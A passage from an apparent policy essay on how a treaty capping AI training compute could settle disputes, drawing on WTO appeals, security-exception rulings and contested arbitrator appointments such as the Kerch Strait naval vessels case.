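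In 2022, ministers promised a fully working dispute settlement system by 2024, but the Appellate Body was still empty after they met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Governments had set the subject aside before that meeting, according to sources cited by Kanth (2026) in *Trade*, and Kanth reported that formal discussion resumed only in June. In October, Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) said the broader reform talks had produced many ideas but so far offered little prospect of agreement.

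### The substitute for appeals

Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules lets two states agree to arbitration. Some members used it in 2020 to create the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), in which they promise each other that they will send appeals to arbitrators instead of the empty Appellate Body.

The MPIA began with 19 members (counting the EU as one), including China, Brazil, Canada and Australia. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) lists seven more that had joined by then, including Japan. Others have joined since, including the Philippines, Malaysia and the United Kingdom. The United States has not joined.

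The first appeal under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) was about Colombia's anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Colombia appealed in October 2022, and the arbitrators finished in 74 days. They applied Article 17.6 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement, which is lenient toward national authorities, and this arguably met one of the main American complaints. Colombia did not report until December 2025 that it had removed the elements of the duties that broke WTO rules.

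In July 2025 arbitrators decided a second case, about Chinese court orders that kept patent owners from suing abroad. They ruled for the EU on the main issue, overturning key parts of a panel report that had favoured China. China could not avoid a binding ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, because it had given up that option in 2020.

Two states can also agree on an appeal procedure for a single case. Türkiye and the EU did this in a dispute over medicines, and the arbitrators took about 90 days. Ala'i counted 13 such procedures, compared with two MPIA cases. *The multi-party interim appeal arbitration arrangement* (Okim and Akpamgbo, 2026) calls the MPIA more of a makeshift than an evolution. That seems fair, since the MPIA works only between governments that already wanted a working appeal.

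### How governments behave without appeals

Governments brought 39 new disputes in 2018 and 5 in 2020. Van den Bossche counted 9 in 2021, 7 in 2022 and 4 in the first eight months of 2023. The collapse of appeals is a plausible cause of the drop, although 2018 was unusually busy because of the first Trump tariffs. Howse wrote in 2023 of a steady stream of cases, which somewhat overstates those numbers. Howse makes a stronger point that panels have mostly kept following the Appellate Body's earlier rulings and that the parties have not pressed them to stop.

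Losing states can now escape any ruling by appealing it, because appeals no longer produce a decision, but they have not always done so. Between December 2019 and September 2023, panels issued 29 reports. States appealed 20 of them, let 5 become binding and had not yet decided about the other 4. The 69% they appealed is close to the 66% they appealed over the whole period from 1995 to 2024, so losing states seem to be appealing about as often as they always did.

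Some governments delay the adoption of a panel report while they negotiate. A panel issued its report on Türkiye's restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles in July 2026, and the two countries have repeatedly asked the Dispute Settlement Body to postpone adopting it, most recently until 17 December. The United States supported a postponement in another case, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). A panel report can therefore serve as a bargaining tool even if it never binds anyone, but only if both sides want a deal.

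### Retaliation in the sample dispute

Suppose the treaty in the sample dispute copied the WTO's procedure, and a panel found that B had broken the cap. A would probably get nothing under the WTO's formula, because arbitrators would compare A's actual exports with what A would have exported if B had obeyed the cap, and a secret model on a military base may not have reduced those exports at all. WTO rules presume that a breach does harm, but the respondent can try to prove otherwise, as the United States did in the dispute over olives.

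The cost of B's run is not a much better measure. At 40% utilisation, reaching the cap takes about 700,000 chip-hours, whether B uses 1,000 chips or 20,000. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole run costs $1.4 million, about a tenth of the EU's annual award for olives. No government would give up a strategic programme to avoid a penalty of that size.

The treaty could instead list penalties in advance. For example, a country that exceeded the cap by a given amount could lose access to imported chips for a set number of months. Arbitrators would then have to establish only the size of the excess. The penalty should rise gradually because the count is uncertain. It could also be larger than the harm, which the WTO does not allow. Governments may resist that, since the WTO's limit protects every member from a ruinous penalty over a minor breach.

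Remedies that apply only to future conduct create another difficulty. Even in an urgent WTO case, a complainant may have to wait 20 days before asking for a panel, and the panel then aims to report within three months. With 20,000 chips, B would finish training in 35 hours. If the treaty banned only the training, B would have nothing left to stop and could keep the model. The treaty should therefore also ban keeping or using the model, so that the breach continues until B deletes it.

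If B valued the model more than the chips, it could still accept the retaliation and carry on. That is tolerable in a dispute over olives, but no loss of trade would make up for the catastrophe that Scher and colleagues fear. Retaliation looks better suited to lesser breaches, such as failing to declare a cluster or turning away inspectors, where B gains less by refusing to comply.

### Should an AI treaty allow appeals?

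Because each case has new panelists, two panels could read the same counting rule differently, as arbitrators under UNCLOS disagreed about the clause in the bluefin tuna case. An appeal court could settle such disagreements. Governments might also accept compulsory jurisdiction more readily if they could appeal a bad ruling. Even the EU, which was not a party to the Inflation Reduction Act case, thought the panel's ruling showed the need for an appeal.

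But appeals took 4.3 months on average when the Appellate Body was working, which is a long time in AI development. They also gave one government a way to disable the whole system. States manage without appeals at the ICJ, and Annex VII awards are final unless the parties agree in advance to allow appeals. WTO members discussed making panel reports final in October 2026.

If states insisted on an appeal stage, the treaty could limit the damage with a few rules:

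- The panel's ruling takes effect at once and stays in effect during the appeal, unless the appeal judges suspend it.
- The ruling becomes final if they have not decided within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days.
- Judges stay in office until their successors arrive.
- The appeal covers the meaning of the treaty, and leaves the number of operations to the panel.

Under these rules, a state that blocked appointments would mainly give up its own right to appeal. If B lost before a panel and no appeal judges were available, the ruling would bind B after 60 days.

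The treaty would also need a way to correct the judges. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can change technical rules quickly, so it could also overrule a court's reading of the cap for future cases. The Council should not be able to reopen a decided case, because B might then persuade an ally on the Council to reverse the result.

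## Who decides whether a national security exception applies?

In the sample dispute, B's last defense is that its site is a matter of national security. If B alone can decide whether that defense is valid, B can end any case by raising it, however well the drafters designed the panels and appeals. Since 2019, WTO panels have held that they may review part of such a claim. The United States has lost five cases under that approach and does not accept the approach.

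### How far does "which it considers" reach?

The GATT is still the WTO's main agreement on trade in goods, and its security exception is Article XXI. Under paragraph (b), a member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, even if the rest of the agreement forbids it. The action must also fall under one of these headings:

- (i) it relates to nuclear materials
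- (ii) it relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that "directly or indirectly" supply a military establishment
- (iii) the state takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations"

Paragraph (a) protects information separately. No member has to disclose anything if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

Under the narrowest reading of "which it considers", the state decides only whether its action is necessary. Under a wider reading, it also decides what its essential security interests are. Under the widest, it also decides whether there is a war or an emergency, so the clause is fully self-judging and no one else can review any part of the decision.

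The grammar allows all of these readings, but the drafting history does not favour the widest. The United States proposed the wording in July 1947 for the charter of a planned trade organisation, and the GATT took it over. The WTO's *Russia* (2019), the report of the first panel to interpret the exception, recounts the American delegation's internal debate. The War Department's representative wanted each state to have the power to interpret the exception for itself. Other delegates feared that some countries would abuse this power, and one thought it better to "abandon all work on the Charter" than to include it. These delegates won the vote. Later in July, an American delegate told the other governments that an exception for anything touching a member's security "would permit anything under the sun".

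### Russia's transit restrictions

The 2019 case was about goods crossing Russia. After a change of government in Kyiv in February 2014, Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. Several countries imposed sanctions on Russia, and Russia banned some of their food in return. Ukraine also chose economic integration with the EU over Russia's customs bloc. When the trade part of Ukraine's agreement with the EU took effect on 1 January 2016, Russia began requiring Ukrainian road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan to detour through Belarus under seal. From July it banned many goods from crossing to Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan at all.

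Russia argued that Article XXI was fully self-judging, so the panel had no jurisdiction and should only record that Russia had invoked the article. It did not try to show that these measures complied with trade rules. The United States, taking part as a third party, sought almost the same result on different grounds. It accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but argued that there was nothing to rule on, because no legal standard exists for judging what a state considers essential to its security. China thought the panel could review Russia's claim, though with "extreme caution", and that a state must invoke the exception in good faith.

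The panel began from the rule that a tribunal decides its own jurisdiction. It then reasoned that the listed headings exist to limit the state's discretion, and that they would limit nothing if the state also decided whether they applied. An outsider can establish whether there is a war and whether a government acted during it. The panel thought the same was true of an "emergency in international relations", which it took to cover armed conflict, the latent threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not count, even serious ones, unless they raise military or public order concerns.

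The panel divided the decisions like this:

| Question | Russia's answer | The panel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a war or emergency? | The state decides | The panel decides |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state decides | The state decides, in good faith |
| Does the measure have anything to do with them? | The state decides | The panel checks that the link is plausible |
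| Is the measure necessary? | The state decides | The state decides |

### Why Russia won

The panel easily established that an emergency existed. The UN General Assembly had recognised by 2016 that the situation involved armed conflict, and Russia had adopted all the disputed measures after the crisis began. The panel considered responsibility for the crisis irrelevant.

Russia said little about its security interests. It asked the panel to consider a "hypothetical" country whose neighbour suffers unrest, loses control of the border, sends refugees across it and imposes sanctions. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia's representative pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's trade reports that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in the east. The panel called this minimally satisfactory. A state acting in good faith may not relabel ordinary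 trade interests as security interests, but it can explain its security interests in less detail the closer the emergency is to war.

The panel let Russia decide whether its measures were necessary and required only that they meet a "minimum requirement of plausibility". It asked whether they were "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect its security. Ukraine argued that Russia was punishing it for its agreement with the EU. The panel replied that Ukraine's choice of the EU was connected to the crisis, and that restricting traffic across an insecure border was a plausible response.

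Russia won the case even though the panel rejected its claim that it alone could decide whether the exception applied. It also benefited from an emergency that it had largely caused. The panel had good reason to avoid ruling on who was responsible for a war, but a state that wants to escape a treaty could exploit this by causing an emergency itself.

### The test in later cases

The plausibility test does exclude some measures. In 2020, a panel applied it to Saudi Arabia, which had broken off relations with Qatar in 2017. Saudi Arabia had then made it very hard for Qataris to hire lawyers or enforce their intellectual property rights there, and had declined to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari network's programmes on a large scale. According to Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, the panel accepted that there was an emergency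 and that fighting terrorism was an essential security interest. It found that the obstacles facing Qataris had a plausible link to that interest, but that the failure to prosecute the broadcaster did not, especially as the piracy also hurt rights holders from other countries.

The United States failed at an earlier step. In 2018 it put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that its security depended on a healthy metals industry. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each brought a case. The United States pointed to worldwide excess capacity in steel, and the record in China's case, published by the WTO (2022), included statements from the G7 and an OECD meeting calling it a serious problem. On 9 December 2022 the panels ruled that the excess capacity did not amount to an emergency in international relations.

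Twelve days later another panel ruled on a United States requirement that importers mark goods from Hong Kong as made in "China". The United States defended the requirement by citing Beijing's erosion of democracy and human rights there. The panel accepted that such concerns could matter, but held that an emergency means "a breakdown or near-breakdown in the relations between states", and that relations had not reached that point. This test sounds stricter than the "heightened tension" of 2019.

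The 2019 panel considered the exception before the alleged breach, while the later panels first decided whether the respondent had broken the rules. Jaffe finds the reasons for considering the exception first unconvincing. In the sample dispute, a tribunal that started with B's security plea might close the case without deciding whether B had exceeded the cap.

The American government rejected all five reports. On Hong Kong, the USTR (2022) said that the marking requirement would stay and that the United States would "not cede our judgment" on essential security to the WTO. The United States then appealed the reports to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear appeals, as Saudi Arabia had done with the ruling against it. Of these rulings on Article XXI, only the one that the respondent won has become binding. Jaffe treats the 2022 reports as the most recent on the exception.

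### The case for letting each state decide

The United States now wants WTO members to overrule these panels. In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), it asks them to adopt an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI, which would need a three-quarters majority. Under this interpretation, each state would decide both whether its action was necessary and whether the listed circumstances existed. A panel would only note that the state had invoked the exception. According to Sharma's *The World Trade Organization at a Crossroads* (2026), the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé that month "failed to bridge the divide" over reform.

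The argument from futility is serious. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes at length from the American paper, whose central point is that no government will withdraw a measure it believes essential to its security because a trade panel disagrees. The record since 2022 supports this. Each ruling that a great power ignores makes the next one a little easier to ignore, so a court may protect its authority by staying out of such disputes.

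Judges are also badly placed to second-guess a threat assessment because they cannot see most of the intelligence behind it. A government that has to justify its decision may also have to reveal what it knows. Some states will not join a treaty if outsiders can review such decisions. The widespread abuse that some feared had not occurred either. The 2019 panel observed that governments had mostly invoked heading (iii) in armed conflicts and acute crises, and had generally shown restraint.

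An exception can be self-judging and still leave harmed states a remedy. In December 2024 the Biden administration suggested that a state hurt by a security measure should bring a non-violation claim. In such a claim, the complainant argues, without alleging a breach, that the measure has taken away benefits it could reasonably expect. It seeks compensation or permission to withdraw benefits of its own. The respondent keeps its measure, and no one reviews its reasons. The IELP Blog asked whether the Trump administration still supported the idea, since the passages it quoted from the 2026 paper do not mention it.

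The American position is weaker on the legal text. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a law review article by trade lawyers, finds no support for it in the wording, purpose or drafting history of Article XXI. The 1947 vote is a particular problem for that position. However, governments drafting a new treaty can choose their own wording, and the practical arguments would still apply to them.

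### China's complaint about chips

The dispute closest to AI has never reached a panel. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment to China. China complained to the WTO (DS615) on 12 December, three days after the steel rulings.

China argued that the United States was protecting its technological lead and calling this security. According to Jaffe, China noted in its complaint that American controls covered about 2,800 items, compared with roughly 1,800 under international arrangements. It objected that the rules applied to civilian products and forced companies in third countries to comply. Its main legal claims were that the controls discriminated against China and restricted exports in ways the GATT forbids.

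In response, a US spokesperson told Reuters that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security, as quoted in PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*. The United States still agreed to consultations. When Taiwan asked to join them, the American ambassador, Pagán (2023), accepted the request but repeated that WTO dispute settlement could not review or resolve security issues.

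China has revised its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, without asking for a panel. It may see little to gain, since the United States could block an unfavorable ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, and if China lost, the panel would have found the U.S. export controls lawful. China also uses export controls. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals with military uses, and it eased some of those controls in 2025.

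Jaffe expects that the United States would struggle to prove an emergency if a panel did hear the case. Heading (ii) would be a better defence, because advanced chips can supply a military establishment "indirectly", and Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had bought Nvidia chips despite the ban. No panel has ruled on the limits of that heading. When Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls in 1949, it warned that practically anything could count as war potential, a concern that applies even more to general-purpose chips.

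### When the treaty leaves out "considers"

The International Court of Justice has reviewed security claims more closely under treaties with different wording. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), decided after the United States had stopped participating, the Court applied a 1956 friendship treaty that allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The Court noted that this treaty, unlike the GATT, did not refer to what a party "considers" necessary, and concluded that it could decide the question itself. It held that mining Nicaragua's harbours could not be necessary. It was also not persuaded that the 1985 American trade embargo was necessary, because the United States had criticised the same Nicaraguan policies for years before imposing it.

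The Court followed this approach in *Oil Platforms* (2003), about American attacks on Iranian installations, though it rejected Iran's claim on other grounds. In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), it considered an American order freezing Iranian property. The judges said that even if the United States had some discretion, they could not simply accept its word, and that the reasons given in the order were about finance. A government that intends to plead security should therefore record a security reason when it acts.

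A court can still review a state's use of a security exception that depends on what the state "considers" harmful. A 1986 convention let France refuse Djibouti's request for help with a criminal investigation if France considered that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. In 2008 the International Court of Justice held that France still had to use this discretion in good faith. It accepted France's grounds, but found that France had broken a separate duty to give reasons for refusing. Drafters who want to exclude good-faith review would have to do so expressly, which would be embarrassing to propose.

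### What counts as a military activity at sea?

The exclusion of "military activities" from arbitration under UNCLOS raises the same question, because a state can try to avoid a ruling altogether by describing its conduct as military. Tribunals have insisted on deciding for themselves whether that description is accurate.

The tribunal in the 2016 South China Sea arbitration declined to rule on a stand-off at Second Thomas Shoal, where Chinese ships were trying to stop supplies from reaching Philippine marines on a grounded warship. It did rule on China's construction of artificial islands, because China had publicly described that work as civilian, so the arbitrators would not treat it as military.

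The Kerch Strait seizure was harder to classify. On 25 November 2018 two Ukrainian gunboats and a tug, sailing from Odesa to Mariupol, tried to pass through the strait into the Sea of Azov. Russian coast guard vessels blocked them, and one rammed the tug. The Ukrainian ships waited for hours, then turned back that evening. The coast guard chased and fired on them, wounding several sailors, and seized the three ships and the 24 men aboard. Russia charged the men with crossing its border illegally.

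Ukraine began a second arbitration in 2019. The parties' positions were awkward for both. Russia had prosecuted the sailors like ordinary offenders, but argued that the incident was military and so excluded. Ukraine regarded them as prisoners of war, but argued that Russia had been enforcing its laws. (Russia's exclusion for law enforcement did not help it, because it covers only certain fishing and research rules.)

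The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea made a preliminary assessment in May 2019, when Ukraine asked for the men's release. It held that whether an activity is military depends on an objective assessment of the activity in its circumstances. The type of ship is not decisive, since navies sometimes do police work and coast guards sometimes fight. Under this test, the seizure looked more like law enforcement than military activity.

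In June 2022 the arbitrators hearing the full case treated the early confrontation as military and outside their jurisdiction. They found that what happened after the arrest, including the detention and prosecution of the crew, was not military, so that part of the case could continue. They postponed deciding exactly when the events stopped being military.

A tribunal could divide B's conduct in the same way. Soldiers guarding the site would not make the training run military, just as a naval crew does not make every voyage a military operation. A run to build a targeting system probably would be military, but a run for a company renting space on the base probably would not. If B had said publicly that the site did medical research, that could count against it. The tribunal might be able to review B's failure to register its chips even if it could not review the run itself.

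### Three clauses for the sample dispute

The drafters could choose among these versions of a security clause:

- Self-judging clause: "Nothing in this treaty prevents a party from taking any action that it considers necessary for its essential security. That party alone decides whether this article applies."
- Emergency clause: "Nothing in this treaty prevents a party from taking any action that it considers necessary for its essential security in time of war or other emergency in international relations. The tribunal decides whether such an emergency exists."
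- Necessity clause: "A party may exceed a limit in this treaty only as far as necessary to protect itself against an armed attack or the imminent threat of one. The tribunal decides whether the action meets this test. This article does not excuse a failure to declare chips or admit inspectors."

B's plea would fare very differently under each:

| Clause | If A and B are rivals at peace | If A and B are close to war |
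|---|---|---|
| Self-judging | B wins | B wins |
| Emergency | B loses | B probably wins |
| Necessity | B loses | B probably loses, unless lawful steps could not have protected it |

Under the self-judging clause, the tribunal would record that B had invoked the exception and close the case, even if B had trained an ordinary commercial model. The treaty could let A seek compensation, as the Biden administration suggested for trade, but A's losses would be as hard to measure as trade losses are under the WTO's formula for retaliation.

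This clause would also do more damage in an AI treaty than in a trade agreement. Most traded goods, such as olives or furniture, have nothing to do with security, so a broad exception leaves most of a trade agreement intact. An AI treaty of this kind exists because governments regard advanced AI as a security matter, so the exception would cover almost everything in it. B could break the cap while A still had to respect it. If B needs a way out on its own judgement, it can already use the withdrawal clause, which at least gives A notice and eventually frees A as well.

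Competition over AI would not be enough to invoke the emergency clause in peacetime, given how the 2022 panels treated the United States. In a real crisis, B would only need to make the plausible claim that it feared attack and that the model might help its defence. The plea could still fail if most of the run took place before the emergency, as it would if B used 1,000 chips for 29 days and the crisis began in the fourth week.

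The rule that it doesn't matter who caused the emergency is a greater worry. A could threaten to bomb the site and so create the emergency that excuses B, or B could provoke a border clash before starting its run. The drafters could deny the exception to a state that caused the emergency, but the tribunal would then have to assign blame, which the 2019 panel was careful not to do. The drafters should also leave out the GATT's heading on military supplies. It covers goods supplied to a military establishment, such as chips delivered to an army base, so B could rely on it without any emergency.

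The necessity clause is the hardest for B to satisfy. If B claimed that it had intelligence of a secret training run by A and had to keep up, the tribunal would ask why B did not demand an inspection of A's data centres, and whether B's orders at the time mentioned this threat or only the model's commercial value. B would also have to admit inspectors during the proceedings. That gives A real protection, but a great power may refuse to sign, given that the United States refused to accept even a much lighter review of its steel tariffs.

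## Who appoints the arbitrators, and can a state block them?

Even if a treaty lets a tribunal review B's security plea, B can try to stop the tribunal from hearing the case. It can refuse to name its own arbitrator, reject everyone A suggests, or challenge the arbitrators once they have started work. Under most modern treaties, if the parties fail to name arbitrators, a neutral office-holder called the appointing authority names them. Challenges to sitting arbitrators are harder to handle, and in Ukraine's second case against Russia they helped delay a hearing by two and a half years.

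### Three appointing authorities

Under Article 3 of Annex VII of UNCLOS, the state bringing a case names one arbitrator, who may be its own national, and the respondent has 30 days to name another. The two governments have 60 days from the start of the case to agree on the other three, who normally come from other countries. If either deadline passes, the claimant has two weeks to ask the President of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to fill the empty seats. The President must do so within 30 days and consult both governments, but doesn't need their consent.

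A respondent that refuses to cooperate can therefore delay an Annex VII tribunal for about 104 days (60 + 14 + 30). Ukraine's second case took nearly that long even though Russia named its own arbitrator on time. The two governments could not agree on the other three, and the tribunal was complete 98 days after Ukraine's notice.

The WTO appoints panelists faster. Its secretariat suggests candidates, and if the parties have not agreed on the panelists within 20 days of the panel's creation, either party can ask the Director-General to choose. Directors-General have completed more than half of all panels this way.

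The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) has a role only if a treaty or the parties provide for one, for example by adopting the PCA's 2012 rules. The Secretary-General may then appoint arbitrators, choose someone else to appoint them, or decide whether an arbitrator has to step down. The PCA has counted more than a thousand requests for the Secretary-General to act in these ways, though most presumably came from investors and companies.

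| | UNCLOS Annex VII | WTO panel | PCA rules, three arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Each side names one, and they agree on three | The parties agree on all three | Each side names one, and those two choose the chair |
| Fallback | President of ITLOS | Director-General | Secretary-General |
| When the fallback applies | After 30 days for the respondent's seat, 60 for the rest | After 20 days | After 30 days for each step |
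| Time limit for the appointer | 30 days | 10 days | No fixed number of days |
| Who rules on a request to remove an arbitrator | No rule | Chair of the Dispute Settlement Body | Secretary-General |

A respondent cannot stop any of these procedures by staying silent, but it might be able to block appointments by keeping the appointer's office vacant. WTO members choose the Director-General by consensus, and from September 2020 to February 2021 they had none, partly because the United States opposed the leading candidate. The need for consensus also left the Appellate Body without members. ITLOS is better protected because its judges elect their own President. If the President is unavailable or is a national of one of the parties, the next most senior eligible judge makes the appointments.

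### How three governments escaped arbitration in 1950

Treaties did not always have a complete fallback for appointments. The peace treaties that Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania signed in 1947 obliged them to respect human rights. Britain and the United States soon accused all three of breaking that promise, most famously over Hungary's trial of Cardinal Mindszenty. The treaties sent such disputes to three-member commissions, with each side naming one member and the two sides agreeing on the third. If they could not agree within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint that member.

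The three governments appointed nobody. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for advice, and in March 1950 the judges replied that the governments had a legal duty to appoint their members. In July they added, by 11 votes to 2, that the Secretary-General could not name the third member if a government ignored that duty. Under the treaties, the Secretary-General could break a deadlock over the third seat, but nobody could fill a party's own seat, and the parties had not accepted a commission with only two members.

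The legal principle that a treaty should be read so that it works would have helped the accusers, but the judges refused to apply it because their job was to interpret the treaties, not to revise them. The commissions never met, and the three governments escaped judgement on their first breach by also breaking their obligation to appoint commissioners.

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, then drafted rules under which the ICJ's president would fill any seat that a government left empty. Governments would not accept the rules as a general convention in the 1950s, but a generation later they accepted a similar fallback in UNCLOS as part of a larger bargain.

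### NAFTA's missing roster

Under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which bound the United States, Canada and Mexico from 1994 to 2020, the fallback for appointing panelists depended on a roster that all three governments had to agree on. If a government failed to choose its panelists, they would be drawn by lot from this roster of up to 30 people. For most of the time NAFTA was in force, the governments did not keep a roster in place. Each government could also reject anyone who was not on the roster without giving a reason, so with no roster it could reject every candidate.

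In 2000, Mexico asked for a NAFTA panel on its sugar's access to the American market. The United States did not agree on the members, and no panel sat. Mexico later taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which hit American corn syrup. It defended the tax as a response to an American breach of NAFTA, but the United States challenged the tax at the WTO and won. In 26 years, NAFTA produced only three rulings in general disputes between its governments, the last in 2001.

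The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA, fixed this with a few sentences. Each government designates up to 10 people, and if the three governments cannot agree on the roster within a month, the people they designated form it anyway. If the respondent does not attend the drawing of lots to decide who picks the chair, the complainant picks one from the roster. Panels decided five disputes in the agreement's first five years, including one over cars that the United States lost.

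Failure to form a panel could be more dangerous under an AI treaty than it was in the sugar dispute. When Mexico could not get a panel, it took its own measures by taxing soft drinks. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, A's own measures could include attacking a data centre.

### The leak in Croatia and Slovenia's case

A tribunal may not survive even after every seat is filled. Croatia and Slovenia agreed in 2009 to arbitrate their border. In July 2015 newspapers published intercepted phone calls between Jernej Sekolec, the arbitrator Slovenia had named, and an official on its legal team. Sekolec had told the official about the arbitrators' private discussions, and the two had talked about how to influence the other arbitrators. Sekolec and the official resigned almost at once. Croatia's parliament voted to leave the arbitration, and Croatia's own appointee resigned too. Slovenia's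 next choice, the French judge Ronny Abraham, stepped down within a week.

The agreement let the tribunal's president fill a seat if a party did not. The president, Gilbert Guillaume, appointed a Norwegian and a Swiss, so neither country still had an arbitrator of its own. In 2016 the new tribunal held that Slovenia had broken the agreement, but not so seriously that Croatia could end it, because the new members could consider everything afresh. The tribunal drew the border in 2017, but Croatia rejected the award.

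The fallback rule allowed the case to continue, but Croatia had a real grievance and had lost confidence in the case. A similar leak in the sample dispute could be worse, because an arbitrator might pass details of B's military site to A. The treaty would have to ban private contact between arbitrators and the governments that appointed them, and B might reasonably ask what would happen to an arbitrator who broke the ban.

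### Two successful challenges in the naval vessels case

Russia's campaign over the arbitrators in Ukraine's second case began after more than four years of proceedings. The case concerns the ships and sailors that Russia seized near the Kerch Strait in 2018. Ukraine had named Christopher Greenwood, and Russia Vladimir Golitsyn. The President of ITLOS had named Donald McRae, Rüdiger Wolfrum and Gudmundur Eiriksson, with McRae presiding. When Golitsyn died in March 2023, the others extended the deadline for Russia to choose a successor, and it chose Alexander Vylegzhanin.

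On 24 November 2023 Russia challenged McRae and Wolfrum, asking for their removal. Both belonged to the Institute of International Law, a private association of senior lawyers, and had voted for its declaration on aggression in Ukraine on 1 March 2022, five days after the full-scale invasion began. Russia argued that they had taken a side on its alleged responsibility for "gross violations of international law" and had failed to disclose this.

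Annex VII has no procedure for challenging arbitrators, so the three other arbitrators devised one. On 6 March 2024, Eiriksson and Vylegzhanin, Russia's appointee, upheld the challenges to McRae and Wolfrum, who both resigned that day. Greenwood, Ukraine's appointee, dissented. If party appointees tend to side with the government that named them, Eiriksson's vote decided the outcome.

The ruling is debatable. A government may reasonably doubt an arbitrator who has publicly condemned its war, even in a case about events more than three years earlier. But 141 states condemned the invasion in the UN General Assembly the day after the institute's vote, so the opinion was common. Under a strict rule, the more widely lawyers have condemned a state's conduct, the more easily that state can object to its arbitrators.

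### The argument over replacements

After successfully challenging two arbitrators, Russia argued that Annex VII provided no way to replace them. The fallback applies 60 days after the respondent receives notice of the case, and Russia had received that notice in April 2019. The tribunal's rules adapted the deadline for replacing an arbitrator who died, withdrew or became unable to serve, but did not mention one removed after a challenge. Russia wanted the remaining arbitrators to create a procedure, and they declined by two votes to one.

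Ukraine turned to the President of ITLOS, Tomas Heidar, in July 2024. The parties had already agreed on some criteria, including that nobody who had voted for the declaration could serve. Heidar invited both governments to a meeting in Hamburg on 30 July. Russia said that its delegates could not get visas in time and that such consultations had no legal basis. It later offered 8 August at the earliest, the day Heidar's 30 days ran out. Heidar asked for names by letter instead, but Russia refused to suggest any.

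On 8 August Heidar appointed James Kateka and Joanna Mossop, and made Eiriksson president of the tribunal. Russia suspended its participation the next day. Mossop withdrew four days after that. Ukraine asked for another replacement at once, but Heidar told it to negotiate with Russia for 60 days first, and he did not appoint Kathy-Ann Brown until October.

Russia also asked for Kateka's removal. He had abstained on the institute's declaration, but Russia objected to his comments on the draft, his repost of praise for a Kenyan ambassador's speech about Ukraine, and his part in an earlier ITLOS order in the same dispute. Kateka stayed out of the deliberations, and the challenge failed in April 2025. Eiriksson and Greenwood outvoted Vylegzhanin on the declaration and the repost, and all three rejected the objection about the earlier order.

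The full tribunal then had to decide whether its members held their seats lawfully. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on the Objection to the Constitution of the Arbitral Tribunal* (2025), dated 29 July, the arbitrators ruled four to one that they did. Kateka and Brown voted on a question that concerned their own appointments, which looks awkward, but the outcome would have been the same without them, by two votes to one.

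The arbitrators relied on Article 3(f), under which "any vacancy" is filled in the same way as the original appointment. Russia read the fallback as applying only while a tribunal was first being set up, which meant a later vacancy could end the case. The arbitrators rejected that reading because it would defeat the purpose of the article. The ICJ had refused to apply the same principle to the peace treaties in 1950. The arbitrators could apply it because their treaty had a rule on vacancies to interpret, while the peace treaties had no rule for filling a party's empty seat.

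They were more cautious about Heidar's conduct. They could check whether he had ignored a mandatory rule or made an obvious mistake, but could not replace his judgement with their own. Article 3 required him to consult the parties but did not specify how, and earlier ITLOS presidents had also consulted by letter, even when a party did not take part in the case. Russia's mistaken belief that the article did not apply did not excuse its refusal to answer.

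### Where the case stands

The tribunal scheduled a hearing for January 2026, but Vylegzhanin withdrew in December because of ill health. The arbitrators postponed the hearing, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Postponement of Hearing on the Merits* (2026). Heidar appointed Nguyễn Hồng Thao in February, and the arbitrators rescheduled the hearing for July. Nguyễn left on 30 May, and Alberto Székely took the seat on 24 July, according to the Court's *Dispute Concerning the Detention of Ukrainian Naval Vessels and Servicemen*. The new hearing dates had passed two weeks earlier.

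| Who left | Why | Successor | Time until the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golitsyn, March 2023 | Died | Vylegzhanin | 9 weeks |
| McRae and Wolfrum, March 2024 | Successful challenges | Kateka and Mossop | 22 weeks |
| Mossop, August 2024 | Withdrew | Brown | 11 weeks |
| Vylegzhanin, December 2025 | Ill health | Nguyễn | 7 weeks |
| Nguyễn, May 2026 | Left the tribunal | Székely | 8 weeks |

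The hearing took place behind closed doors in The Hague on 30 November and 1 December 2026, without Russia. Militarnyi's *Final Hearings Begin in The Hague Regarding Russia’s Seizure of Ukrainian Ships in 2018* (2026) reports that Ukraine wants the tribunal to find that Russia violated the immunity of Ukrainian warships, and to award compensation for the damage to the ships and their crews. Ukraine's representative, Anton Korynevych, said this was the last procedural stage and that he hopes for a decision in 2027. A party's absence does not stop an Annex VII case, and the award will bind Russia.

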